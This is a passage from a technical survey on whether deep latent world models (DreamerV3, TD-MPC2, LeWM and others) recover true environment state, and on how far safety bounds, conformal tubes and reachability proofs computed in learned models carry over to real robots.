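For continuous variables, the amount of labeled data needed to locate the hazard depends on the degree of identifiability. Suppose the knife is dangerous when its position $z_2$ is greater than 2. If the latent variables are recovered up to a rotation or any other invertible linear map, the dangerous region still lies on one side of a flat boundary, but the boundary's orientation is unknown. With $d$ latent variables, exact readings of the knife's position in $d$ suitably different states are enough to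 determine its position in every state. If the position is recovered up to a monotonic rescaling, the learner only has to find where 2 falls on the learned scale. After an arbitrary invertible transformation, the boundary can have any shape, and the learner may need labels all along it. If only the square of the position is recovered, no number of labels is enough, because 2.5 and $-2.5$ have the same square.

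Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in rotated coordinates gives the same plan and the same cost as planning in the true ones, but only if rotation doesn't change the cost function. Distance to a goal meets this condition if the same encoder is used for the goal. A penalty on the knife's position alone changes under rotation, so using it requires first finding the knife's direction.

Approximate recovery can also leave large errors in a dangerous region that makes up little of the data, because the error bounds are averages over the training distribution. The same problem arises when a decoder misreads a rare state, and labels may not reveal it.

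## Do deep latent world models learn the state of their environment?

Latent world models used in practice handle tasks far more complex than the combination lock, such as finding diamonds in Minecraft from images. But they can score well without learning the true latent state, and experiments from 2026 suggest that this often happens.

### How three world models learn

In each method, the encoder produces a latent vector $z_t$, and the learned dynamics predict the next vector from $z_t$ and the action. An obvious training loss is the squared prediction error,

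$$\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2.$$

An encoder that maps every image to the same vector makes this loss zero but is useless. Researchers call this failure collapse, and each method prevents it differently.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamerV3, which prevents collapse by reconstructing images. A recurrent network keeps a summary $h_t$ of the past. The encoder combines $h_t$ with the current image to produce a code $z_t$, and a decoder rebuilds the image from $h_t$ and $z_t$. Another network predicts the code from $h_t$ alone. Training reduces the mismatch between the prediction and the code only while it is above about 1.44 bits, because otherwise the encoder could make the code easier to predict by leaving out information. The agent learns to act from imagined sequences of 16 steps, and a critic network estimates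 the reward after that.

With a single configuration, DreamerV3 matched or beat specialized methods across more than 150 tasks and found diamonds in every Minecraft run. Its performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct images and much less on learning to predict rewards.

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) leaves out the decoder. Its encoder must produce latent states that can be used to predict rewards and values, which would be impossible if it mapped every observation to the same vector. The agent simulates short action sequences in the latent space and scores each by its predicted rewards plus the learned value of its final state. It takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. One set of hyperparameters worked for 104 control tasks.

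*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called LeWM on recorded images and actions, without reconstruction or rewards. LeWM prevents collapse with the penalty from LeJEPA, which projects the encoded vectors onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each projection is from a normal distribution. To act, the agent encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final vector is close to the goal's vector.

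### How they differ from the provable algorithms

| | PCID, HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Exploration aimed at unfamiliar or hard-to-reach states | The agent's attempts to earn reward, with some randomness | The agent's attempts to earn reward | Fixed recordings |
| What training predicts | Past actions, real or fake transitions, or functions of the next observation | Images, rewards and the next code | Rewards, values and the next vector | The next vector |
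| Latent state | One of a few labels | A discrete code and a continuous memory | A continuous vector | A continuous vector |
| What is proved | A policy cover or a near-optimal policy | No recovery guarantee | No recovery guarantee | Recovery for the related LeJEPA objective, under Gaussian assumptions |

PCID, HOMER and MusIK avoid collapse because their prediction targets don't depend on the encoder. A constant encoder would leave the targets unchanged and predict them badly. In a latent world model, the encoder produces both the input and the target of the prediction, so it can reduce the loss by making the target easier to predict.

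The other important difference is in the training data. A provable algorithm keeps exploring until it can reach every state that matters. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn mostly from data their own policies collect. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that LeWM needs recordings that already cover the environment well enough.

### What makes a world model faithful?

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested whether these models learn the dynamics of very simple environments. They call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions once it has seen enough observations:

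- Predicting and encoding agree. If the learned dynamics $\hat f$ start from $z_t$ and apply the action $a_t$, the result is the vector that the encoder produces after the real transition: $\hat f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}$.
- Two different states never have the same latent vector.

The definition assumes deterministic dynamics. In a deterministic block MDP, the true decoder and the correct transition table would meet both conditions.

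To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduced latent rollout consistency (LRC). They encode the start of a recorded episode, then apply the learned dynamics to the recorded actions $k$ times without showing the model another observation. They compare the result $\hat z_k$ with the vector $z_k$ that the encoder computes from the real observations:

$$\mathrm{LRC}(k) = R^2(z_k, \hat z_k).$$

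Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation between episodes that the predictions explain. It is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for always guessing the average. For the second condition, they trained small networks, called probes, to estimate positions and velocities from the latent vectors.

The experiments used three simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright, and in CartPole it does the same by moving a cart. In Reacher, it moves a two-jointed arm to a target. Three to six numbers describe the full state of each task. Each method learned either from those numbers or from images, with four random seeds per combination. The test data were 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task.

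### High reward with poor predictions

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from images even when their latent predictions were poor. The table shows LRC after ten steps on CartPole. In the last column, the model received images and the true velocities while encoding, but predicted later steps without them.

| Model | State | Images | Images and velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95% | 64% | 38% |
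| TD-MPC2 | 97% | 30% | 81% |
| LeWM | 100% | 97% | 99.6% |

LeWM's predictions were much better, but it earned a reward of only 151 from images, compared with 757 from the state. Swinging the pole up takes longer than ten steps, and LeWM has no learned value for judging which short-term results are promising.

A learned value also explains how TD-MPC2 can succeed with poor predictions. Its usual controller plans only three steps ahead and uses the value to estimate the return after that. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the reward, value and policy networks and planned with the frozen latent dynamics alone, using a probe to measure the distance to the goal. With horizons long enough to swing the pole up, the models trained on states still scored about 900 out of 1,000. The models trained on images scored at most about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, planning one step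 ahead was enough, so both kinds of model did well.

They also tested a published TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks. Although it received states rather than images, its reward on a task had little relation to its 30-step LRC (rank correlation $-0.11$). With only 30 tasks, a weak relationship is still possible, but a strong positive one is unlikely. On most of the walking tasks, the model reached nearly the maximum reward with an LRC close to zero.

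The random test actions may have led to situations that the agents rarely meet in practice, so the researchers repeated the main tests on trajectories from each model's own controller. LRC was the same or lower in every case except LeWM on Reacher from images.

However, a low LRC doesn't always mean the learned dynamics are wrong. In a simulation with perfect dynamics and a slightly noisy encoder, LRC collapsed while the reward could stay high. Decoding the predicted vectors into physical units gave less extreme results for the image-based models, but the models ranked in the same order.

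### Why velocity is hard

The probes usually recovered positions from the latent vectors with at most 7% of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels. For velocities, this relative error was 3–22%, and models trained on images did much worse than those trained on states. Frame stacking is meant to solve this decodability problem. With one frame instead of three, TD-MPC2 and LeWM had velocity errors of about 130%, so their latent vectors contained essentially no information about velocity.

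Giving the models the true velocities improved TD-MPC2's and LeWM's predictions but not DreamerV3's. This may be because DreamerV3 received the velocities only when it encoded an image, so the network that predicts the next code without an image never received them.

Even with true velocities, TD-MPC2's predictions got much worse over longer horizons. The one-frame version had an LRC of 80% after ten steps but only 5% after 30. It still earned about as much reward as the version trained on states.

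LeWM can also fail when its observations contain the complete state. The researchers passed the CartPole state through an invertible function with up to three layers and gave LeWM the output. LeWM could solve the task only with zero or one layer. Identifiability theory often assumes an invertible observation function, but these results show that the inverse can be hard to learn in practice, even for a state with five numbers.

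### Why probes can miss the fault

A probe reads the state from the encoder's output, so it tests the encoder but not the learned dynamics. Suppose an encoder perfectly separates $u$, $v$, $y$ and $z$ from the PCID example, but the learned dynamics confuse actions 1 and 2. A planner using those dynamics would choose the wrong actions, even though a probe would identify every state correctly.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested a CartPole planner that was given the true state. When they added noise to the transitions in its model, the reward and LRC both fell, but the probe's accuracy stayed at 100%.

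Small encoding errors can also grow. If the encoder's estimate of the cart's velocity is off by 0.1 metres per second, the predicted position will be off by 6 centimetres after 30 steps (0.6 seconds), even if the estimate of the current position was perfect. An error in the velocity of a pole balancing upright grows even faster, because the pole falls away from the balance point.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND. In the Atari game Pong, linear probes explained 97–98% of the variation in the ball's position. In Breakout, they explained over 80% of the variation in its horizontal position but less than 60% in its vertical position. Probes on raw pixels failed to find the ball, so the models had learned something useful.

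Zhang also shifted IRIS's internal vectors along the directions that the probes found. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, which suggests that IRIS uses this information. But the test measured only the size of the change, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. A large enough shift in almost any direction might change the predictions.

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the world models of DIAMOND and four other agents. They trained each agent normally, froze its world model, and trained a new policy entirely inside it. Scores in Pong run from $-21$ to 21. DIAMOND's original policy scored 19.7 in the real game, but the new one scored $-9.6$. For DreamerV3, the score fell from $-5.5$ to $-20.9$. In a wider test of four agents on 26 Atari games, each agent's new policies did worse than its original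 ones in at least 22 games.

When an independently trained policy played inside the frozen models, the ball or paddle sometimes disappeared, and the ball changed direction for no reason. The games had looked consistent when the original policies played. A world model can therefore seem accurate as long as the agent behaves as it did during training.

These were single training runs, and the test is demanding. A policy that trains inside a fixed model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, which go uncorrected because the model no longer learns from new real data as it does in normal training. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may mainly supply extra training examples close to what the agent is already doing. They tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but Simulus, another of the five agents,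 did not, so this is only part of the explanation.

### Does control need the whole state?

Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting images far into the future is difficult and doesn't necessarily lead to good control. They want a "maximally useful" model, which predicts how much reward a sequence of actions will earn. For example, a model for a parcel-sorting robot may not need to represent the wall behind the parcels. A model built to predict reward could, by design, give different states the same vector, which the definition of a faithful model rules out. Its latent predictions could also contain large errors that don't affect the predicted reward.

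An agent that keeps replanning doesn't need accurate long-term predictions. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) reports tests on a robot that pushed blocks. The model's error in predicting a learned reward rose from 7% of the reward's spread one step ahead to 43% seven steps ahead, the furthest the robot planned. If the robot replans after each step, it can correct some of these errors before they matter.

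Some of the benefit of learning to predict may not come from accurate predictions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) studied agents that earned rewards for predicting the next observation in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Replacing the correct targets with mismatched ones made the agents' predictions much less accurate, but the agents kept much of their improvement at the tasks.

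These are good reasons not to judge a controller by its latent predictions, but they don't help someone who wants to use the same model for a different purpose. Training a model to predict parcels sorted per hour doesn't require it to represent how close the robot's arm comes to a person. The experiment with TD-MPC2's frozen dynamics shows this problem in a mild form. The problem is mild there because the goal was the same and only the learned value was missing.

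Latent planning can also work well without a reward. In the original tests by Maes and colleagues, LeWM planned better than two similar methods on Reacher and on PushT, where the agent pushes a block into position. It did worse in a simple two-room environment. LeWM's measured surprise was also higher when objects teleported than when they changed colour.

Klindt and colleagues ran a small test on a simulated arm. When the encoder's training data satisfied their theorem's assumptions, planning in its latent space worked about as well as planning with the true joint angles. The plans were worse when the data came from an agent pursuing goals. Latent planning can therefore be nearly optimal, at least with suitable training data.

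### What would narrow the gap?

Better exploration would help with states that the agent rarely visits. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with something close to a random walk in all directions. This suits an arm that can easily reach every position, but not the combination lock. For environments like the lock, a designer could train a world model on data from a policy cover. But coverage alone isn't enough. In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's tests, half of LeWM's training episodes used random actions chosen to cover many states, and LeWM still failed on CartPole from images.

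Making latent states discrete is not enough to get the block MDP guarantees. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, replaced the continuous random part of the latent state with several categorical variables. With 32 variables of 32 values each, there are about $10^{48}$ possible codes, and DreamerV3 also has a continuous memory. Training doesn't ensure that each true state has one code. To use those guarantees, a designer would need far fewer codes, or a reason to believe that each variable depends on only a few others.

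Deep world models can borrow the theory's objectives more easily. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) prevents collapse by training the model to predict the action from two consecutive latent vectors. In one test, the agent controlled one dot while another moved at random. The encoder's output varied in only two important directions, matching the two coordinates of the dot the agent controlled. In a version with a single dot, predictions five steps ahead stayed close to the encoded observations.

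The theory also predicts that one-step action prediction can merge states the agent needs to distinguish. Ivashkov and colleagues say that existing theorems on action prediction don't transfer to their setting, which has continuous states and actions and only one-step prediction. Their test also avoids the velocity problem, because an action moves the dot directly. In CartPole, an action changes the cart's velocity, so a model can't infer the action from two still images unless it also has the cart's earlier velocity.

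*Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) compared several such objectives and found that the accuracy with which a model's latent vectors predict actions does not reliably indicate how well the model plans. On PushT, the sensorimotor model did better on one measure of action prediction, but its latent vectors encoded the block's orientation less accurately. This is probably because the pusher's movement already reveals the action, so representing the block helps little in predicting it.

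Reconstruction has a similar weakness. The ball in Pong covers very few pixels, so getting it wrong barely affects the loss. Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the pixels around the ball. In a separate test of policies trained inside frozen models, this raised the average score from $-19.2$ to $-13.4$ for DreamerV3 and from $-9.6$ to $-1.0$ for DIAMOND. But the scores were still far from the maximum of 21, and someone had to specify that the ball was important.

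Tests on shared benchmarks would show how much the guarantees matter in practice. HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK have mostly been tested on combination locks, while world models are tested on games and simulated robots. *Diffusion Spectral Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) partly closes this gap by testing a representation learning method related to low-rank MDPs on image-based robot tasks. But like most such tests, it measures reward, which doesn't show whether the method has recovered the state.

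A more informative experiment would render the diabolical combination lock as images and run DreamerV3 and MusIK on it. The lock's true states are known, so researchers could check which states each method reaches, which ones it merges, and how far ahead it predicts correctly. They could then run both methods on CartPole with several frames per observation. Dividing each of CartPole's two positions and two velocities into ten intervals gives 10,000 latent states. The experiment would show whether MusIK still works with that many states, which its bound is too loose to predict.

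## Can a safety result computed in a learned latent model be carried back to the real system?

A safety result computed in a learned latent model can in principle be carried back to the real system, if someone can bound the gap between the two. Suppose a latent model predicts that a robot will fall down the stairs in 2% of runs. If the prediction is off by at most one percentage point, the real robot falls in at most 3% of runs. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) proved such a bound in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, but the errors they measured in trained models are too large for the bound to rule out any failure rate. Other methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid this problem, but they rely on assumptions that are hard to check on a real robot.

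### Why model checking needs a small model

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability of an event from a complete list of states and transition probabilities. Suppose that in each step a robot in a corridor moves to the edge of the stairs with probability 0.1, moves to its charging dock with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays where it is. At the edge, it falls with probability 0.05 and otherwise returns to the corridor. Its chances of falling before it docks, $f_c$ from the corridor and $f_e$ from the edge, satisfy

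$$f_c = 0.7 f_c + 0.1 f_e, \qquad f_e = 0.05 + 0.95 f_c,$$

so a robot in the corridor falls with probability 2.4%. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm solve equations like these for every state at once. The answer covers every possible run of the model, including runs too rare to show up in tests.

There is one equation per state, so nobody can write out the equations for all possible camera images, or for the roughly $10^{48}$ codes that DreamerV3's encoder can produce. Delgrange and colleagues therefore limited their latent states to between 9 and 16 bits, which allows 512 to 65,536 states.

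### From one-step errors to failure probabilities

The method assumes that the current observation $x$ contains everything relevant to the future, as in a block MDP. In the experiments, $x$ is a short list of physical quantities, not an image. An encoder $\phi$ maps $x$ to a latent state. The policy chooses actions from the latent state alone, so the same policy can run in the real environment and in the latent model.

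Let $V(x)$ be the discounted probability of failure from $x$, where a failure after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure after 69 steps counts as about 0.5, and one after 200 steps as about 0.13. The model checker computes $\hat V$, the same quantity in the latent model.

Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels, such as "fallen" or "docked", and lead with the same probabilities to each group of bisimilar states. A learned model will rarely achieve this exactly, so Delgrange and colleagues use a bisimulation distance, which measures how differently two states behave from now on. For a fixed policy, the distance is 1 if the labels differ, and otherwise

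$$d(x_1,x_2) = \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1),\, P(\cdot \mid x_2)\big).$$

Here $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance between paired states over all ways of pairing the possible next states of $x_1$ with those of $x_2$. Suppose the robot falls on the next step with probability 0.1 from one state and 0.3 from another, and otherwise reaches the same safe state. The two states are then $0.99 \times 0.2 = 0.198$ apart. The discounted failure probabilities of two states never differ by more than the distance between them.

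Nobody can compute the distance between an unknown continuous system and its latent model directly. The local transition loss is easier to work with:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,a}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid x,a),\ \hat T(\cdot \mid \phi(x),a)\big)\Big].$$

The distribution of the real next observation after encoding is $\phi P$, and $\hat T$ is the latent model's prediction of that distribution. TV is the total variation distance between the two. The average is over the observations and actions that occur when the policy runs for a long time. In a block MDP, the true decoder with the correct transition probabilities has $L = 0$.

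Delgrange and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big|V(x) - \hat V(\phi(x))\big| \le \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma},$$

and that the same expression bounds the average bisimulation distance between an observation and its latent state.

To see why, call the left-hand side $e$. If the agent has already failed at $x$, both values are 1, because the encoder preserves labels. Otherwise the error at $x$ has two sources:

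- The latent model may predict the wrong distribution over next latent states. Since $\hat V$ is between 0 and 1, this adds at most $\gamma L$ on average.
- The latent model's value for the next state may itself be wrong. In the long run, the next observation has the same distribution as the current one, so this adds at most $\gamma e$ on average.

Therefore $e \le \gamma L + \gamma e$, and rearranging gives the bound.

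At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies the loss by 99, and in the worst case that factor could not be much smaller. Suppose the real agent crashes with probability 0.001 at every step, and the latent model predicts that it never will. The loss is then about 0.001, the bound is 0.099, and the true discounted failure probability is 0.090.

### How small the loss must be

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is informative only if $L$ is below about 0.0101. A loss of 0.05, which might suggest a good model, gives a bound of 4.95. Guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.01 requires a loss of about 0.0001.

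To estimate the loss, the designer runs the policy in the real environment for $n$ steps and averages one minus the probability that the model gave to what happened next:

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[1 - \hat T\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid \phi(x_t), a_t\big)\Big].$$

By Hoeffding's inequality, $\ln(4/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ steps are enough for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$. At 95% confidence and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, that is about $2.2 \times 10^8$ steps, or 51 days of pole balancing at 50 steps per second. This bound is loose when nearly all the terms are close to zero, and an inequality that uses their variance would require only on the order of 100,000 steps. Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, but consecutive steps of one run depend on each other.

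A worse problem is that $\hat L$ estimates only an upper bound on $L$, and this bound stays large whenever the latent transitions are random. In the PCID example, action 1 leads from $u$ to $y$ with probability 0.9 and to $z$ with probability 0.1. A latent model with exactly these probabilities has no transition loss, but the bound, which is the average of one minus the predicted probability of the next latent state, is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. To bring $\hat L$ down to 0.0001, the model would have to give an average probability of 0.9999 to the latent state that comes next. Estimating $L$ itself would take many samples of what follows the same observation, which requires a simulator that can return to that observation.

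Dividing a continuous system into cells also makes deterministic motion look random. Suppose a cart always takes ten steps to cross a cell. The latent state records only the cell, so the model's best prediction is that the cart leaves with probability 0.1 at each step. The real cart stays for nine steps and leaves on the tenth. The total variation distance is therefore 0.1 at nine of the steps and 0.9 at the tenth, which averages 0.18. This time the error is in $L$ itself, and the bound treats every error as if it could lead to a crash, even though this one may have nothing to do with safety.

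### One policy, on average

Even a small loss would support a claim about only one policy, because the loss is averaged over the situations that policy gets into. A model checker can search the latent model for the policy with the lowest failure probability, but the bound doesn't cover that policy until someone has measured its loss in the real environment.

The bound also applies to the long-run average error, not to the error from a particular starting state. For a state that makes up a fraction $p$ of the data, the error can be $1/p$ times the average. If episodes last 200 steps, the starting state makes up 0.5% of the data, and guaranteeing an error of 0.01 there requires a loss of about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Delgrange and colleagues also bound how differently two observations with the same latent state can behave, and that bound grows in the same way with the rarity of both observations.

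The proof requires the environment to be ergodic, meaning that the agent settles into the same long-run mix of states wherever it starts. Delgrange and colleagues point out that episodic tasks meet this condition if a reset counts as a transition. The condition fails for a robot that can break down permanently after deployment.

Finally, the labels must be known for every observation. Delgrange and colleagues reserve a few bits of the latent code for them, so the encoder can't lose them. Labelling a failure of a simulated pole only means checking an angle, but labelling one from camera images requires a reliable detector of the danger. The danger may not even be visible in the images, as with the overheating wax in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

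A simpler way to assess a single policy is to count its failures in the real environment, where the designer has to run it anyway. If 300 episodes pass without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 1%. The latent model is worth the extra effort mainly if the designer wants to check many properties or find out which states lead to failure.

### Learning the discrete model

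Delgrange and colleagues start from a policy already trained by deep reinforcement learning. They record its transitions and train a variational autoencoder, called a VAE-MDP, on them. Its encoder turns each observation into a string of bits. Other networks reconstruct the observation from the bits, predict the next string and the reward, and imitate the original policy's actions. The guarantee applies to this imitation, called the distilled policy, and not to the original.

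Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for next strings that the latent model finds improbable. This penalty is a proxy for $L$, so reducing it doesn't necessarily reduce $L$. Training can also collapse, as it can for latent world models. In a CartPole run that sampled its data uniformly, the model ended up using only two latent states. The remedy combined a bonus for using many latent states, a prediction penalty that starts at zero and grows, and more frequent sampling of data from rarely used latent states.

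The experiments covered five simulated control tasks with five random seeds each. The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals, but the measured transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6 in most runs. The paper describes these values as upper bounds on the expected bisimulation distance, but the theorem multiplies the loss by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so this holds only for $\gamma \le 0.5$.

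*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) presents a later version of the VAE-MDP that puts the transition loss directly into the training objective. An extra network learns to detect differences between the real and predicted next latent states, and the latent model learns to remove them. A second penalty makes latent transitions under the distilled policy occur as often as they do in the recordings. The new model also predicts each bit of the next state based on the earlier bits. The VAE-MDP predicted the bits independently, so it couldn't represent even a simple either-or outcome. For example, if the robot will end up either docked or fallen with equal probability, independent bits give a 25% chance of both and a 25% chance of neither.

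The new version trained up to ten times faster and didn't collapse. Delgrange and colleagues then computed how likely each distilled policy is to fail before the episode ends. They used value iteration, which solves the model checker's equations by repeated substitution. In this table, the bound is 99 times the measured loss because $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Task | Latent states | Measured loss | Bound on the average error | Discounted failure probability in the latent model |
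|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53 | 0.035 |

Every bound is far above 1, so none of the failure probabilities in the last column is guaranteed to hold in the real environment. They may still be close to the real values, since part of the measured loss comes from the randomness of the latent transitions. They are also discounted, which makes them smaller than the undiscounted probabilities of failure. If all of CartPole's failures happened at step 200, a discounted value of 0.032 would mean that 24% of episodes fail.

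### Successors

In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) alternate between improving the policy and improving the abstraction during training. The policy therefore acts on latent states from the start and is no longer distilled after training. They also split the environment into rooms and train a policy for leaving each room safely through each exit. A planner then chooses exits using a map and the success probabilities computed in the latent models.

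Splitting the environment into rooms keeps each latent model small and lets a designer reuse a room elsewhere. But the losses depend on where the agent enters a room, which in turn depends on the planner, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate the entrance probabilities under a random planner. In a grid world with moving obstacles, ordinary deep Q-learning failed to reach a distant target even with extra rewards to guide it. The hierarchical controller usually succeeded, at about the rate predicted from the latent models.

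*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) proves that a model that reaches the optimum of its training objective gives an exact bisimulation over segments of an episode, if the model class can represent the true distribution. The model predicts the reward and the end of a segment from only an abstract state and one other latent variable. If these predictions match the real data exactly, the rest of the history can't matter for the real reward or segment end either, given those two variables. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so a designer would still need something like $L$ to measure the remaining error.

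### Conformal bounds on the prediction error

Bounding the size of a model's errors takes much less data than showing that its probabilities are accurate to four decimal places. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) bound the errors with conformal prediction. They collect transitions that the model didn't train on and rank them by prediction error. If a new transition is exchangeable with these, meaning that its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, then its error exceeds the 95th percentile only about 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the errors.

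For a plan of $T$ steps with a total failure probability of $\delta$, each step may fail with probability $\delta/T$. With 20 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 0.0025, and 399 held-out transitions are enough to get a bound. (With so few, it is simply the largest error among them.)

The latent world model is similar to LeWM, but its state also includes recent changes in the encoded vector, which supply velocities. In a test on Reacher without safety constraints, the full method reached the goal in 83.5% of trials, compared with 1% for a version that received two past frames instead.

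The planner surrounds each planned trajectory with a tube of latent states that the robot might reach given the error bounds. It also plans corrections for deviations, which keeps the tube narrow. The whole tube must stay inside a region that a classifier labels safe. Nath and colleagues trained the classifier on images labelled by a simulator, and set its threshold so that at most a fraction $\delta$ of the unsafe images in a held-out set are classified as safe.

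The theorem guarantees that the robot's latent trajectory stays in the tube with probability at least $1-\delta$. This bounds the probability of a collision only if the classifier is also right. The classifier's error rate is an average over a set of sample images, and the rate along a planned route may be higher, because a planner that takes the shortest safe route will often pass close to the boundary, where the classifier is probably least reliable.

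Exchangeability is the more serious assumption. The held-out transitions come from randomized runs, but the planner picks actions because the model predicts good results for them, and some of those predictions are good only because the model is wrong. Nath and colleagues keep the tube within the range of the held-out data, which reduces the mismatch, but they acknowledge that the guarantee still depends on exchangeability. They also compute the tubes from a linear approximation of the learned dynamics, and the error sets don't seem to account for the error of that approximation.

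The planner was tested in about 35 trials on each of three simulated tasks. The robot had to respect a joint limit (Reacher), keep its gripper below 9 cm (Cube), or move a rope around an obstacle (Rope). The table gives the share of trials without a violation.

| Task | With tubes | Same planner without tubes | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 94% | 31% | 0% |
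| Rope | 100% | 69% | 37% |

The tubes clearly helped on two of the tasks. With 35 safe trials out of 35, the true violation rate could still be as high as 8% at 95% confidence, so the experiments can't confirm a guarantee much stronger than that. In the tests on real robot arms, the planner ran without safety constraints.

### Replacing the camera with a model

If engineers already know the physical state and its dynamics, they don't need to discover latent states, but they still lack a formula for the image the camera produces in each state. They can train a network to generate that image and use the network in place of the camera. A computer can then analyse the whole loop, in which the state determines the image, the controller turns the image into an action, and the known dynamics give the next state.

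A verifier works with whole sets of starting states, for example every distance between 20 and 20.6 metres combined with every speed between 10 and 10.3 metres per second. It computes a range for every pixel, then for the braking command, then for the next distance and speed, and repeats this at each time step. If these ranges never include a collision, every starting state in the set is safe. If they do, the ranges may be too wide, so the verifier splits the set and repeats the computation on each part. The resulting guarantee covers every starting state, without averaging or discounting, but it applies to the system with the artificial camera, not the real one.

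Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs) as artificial cameras. A GAN takes random numbers as an extra input to vary its images. These numbers have no physical meaning, so the verifier has to allow for a wide range of them. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the random input, so each state produces exactly one image. It trains the network to reproduce the pixels that matter most to the controller and to make the controller act as it would on the real image. On four tasks, the sets of reachable states were 2 to 637 times smaller than with a GAN.

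With a limit of 400 or 800 seconds of computing time, their verifier proved whether the requirement was satisfied or violated for 99% of the starting states for MountainCar, 96% for Pendulum, 92% for CartPole and 44% for a braking car. Each proof covers 20 steps, which is 0.4 seconds for CartPole and 2 seconds for the car.

A camera model that always produces the same image for a given state leaves out changes in lighting and weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) includes these changes as inputs with a physical meaning and a known range. The verifier allows the inputs to change to any value in their range at every step, which is stricter than necessary because lighting rarely changes 20 times a second.

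Akinwande and colleagues mainly tested their method on a car that must stop before an obstacle up to 60 metres away, from speeds of up to 30 metres per second, over 11.9 seconds. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. A 2025 method by Cai and colleagues, applied to greyscale images from a GAN, had left 3,868 cells undecided. With the same GAN, Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding crashes in 3,464, using 1,043 GPU-hours. With colour images from their own model, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498 within 550 GPU-hours. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 cells had not yet been analysed.

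The crashes are weak evidence against the controller. Full braking slows this car by 7.93 metres per second squared, so in about 31% of the starting states no controller could stop the car in time.

The need to verify networks also limits which controller engineers can use. For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's attention network, which estimates the distance to the obstacle, with a simpler convolutional one. In ten GPU-hours, their method verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network's distance estimates had an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the simpler network.

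Both groups state that their proofs hold only for the artificial camera. Akinwande and colleagues compared their images with held-out frames from a simulator, and no theorem connects either model to a real camera. Geng and colleagues suggest bounding statistically how far the real trajectories stray from the simulated ones, which would bring back an assumption like the one in *Pixels to Proofs*. The bound would have to be small compared with the safety margin. In their braking task, the artificial camera changes the braking command by 0.025 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every error went in the same direction, the car's position after 2 seconds could shift by about half a metre. A proof with a margin of one metre would still hold after that shift, but a guarantee has to cover the largest error in any state and any light, which nobody has bounded.

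## Can block MDP guarantees support a verified safety claim?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems numerical safety guarantees that other people can audit. The proposed approaches use a world model to describe mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification to define which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to prove that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

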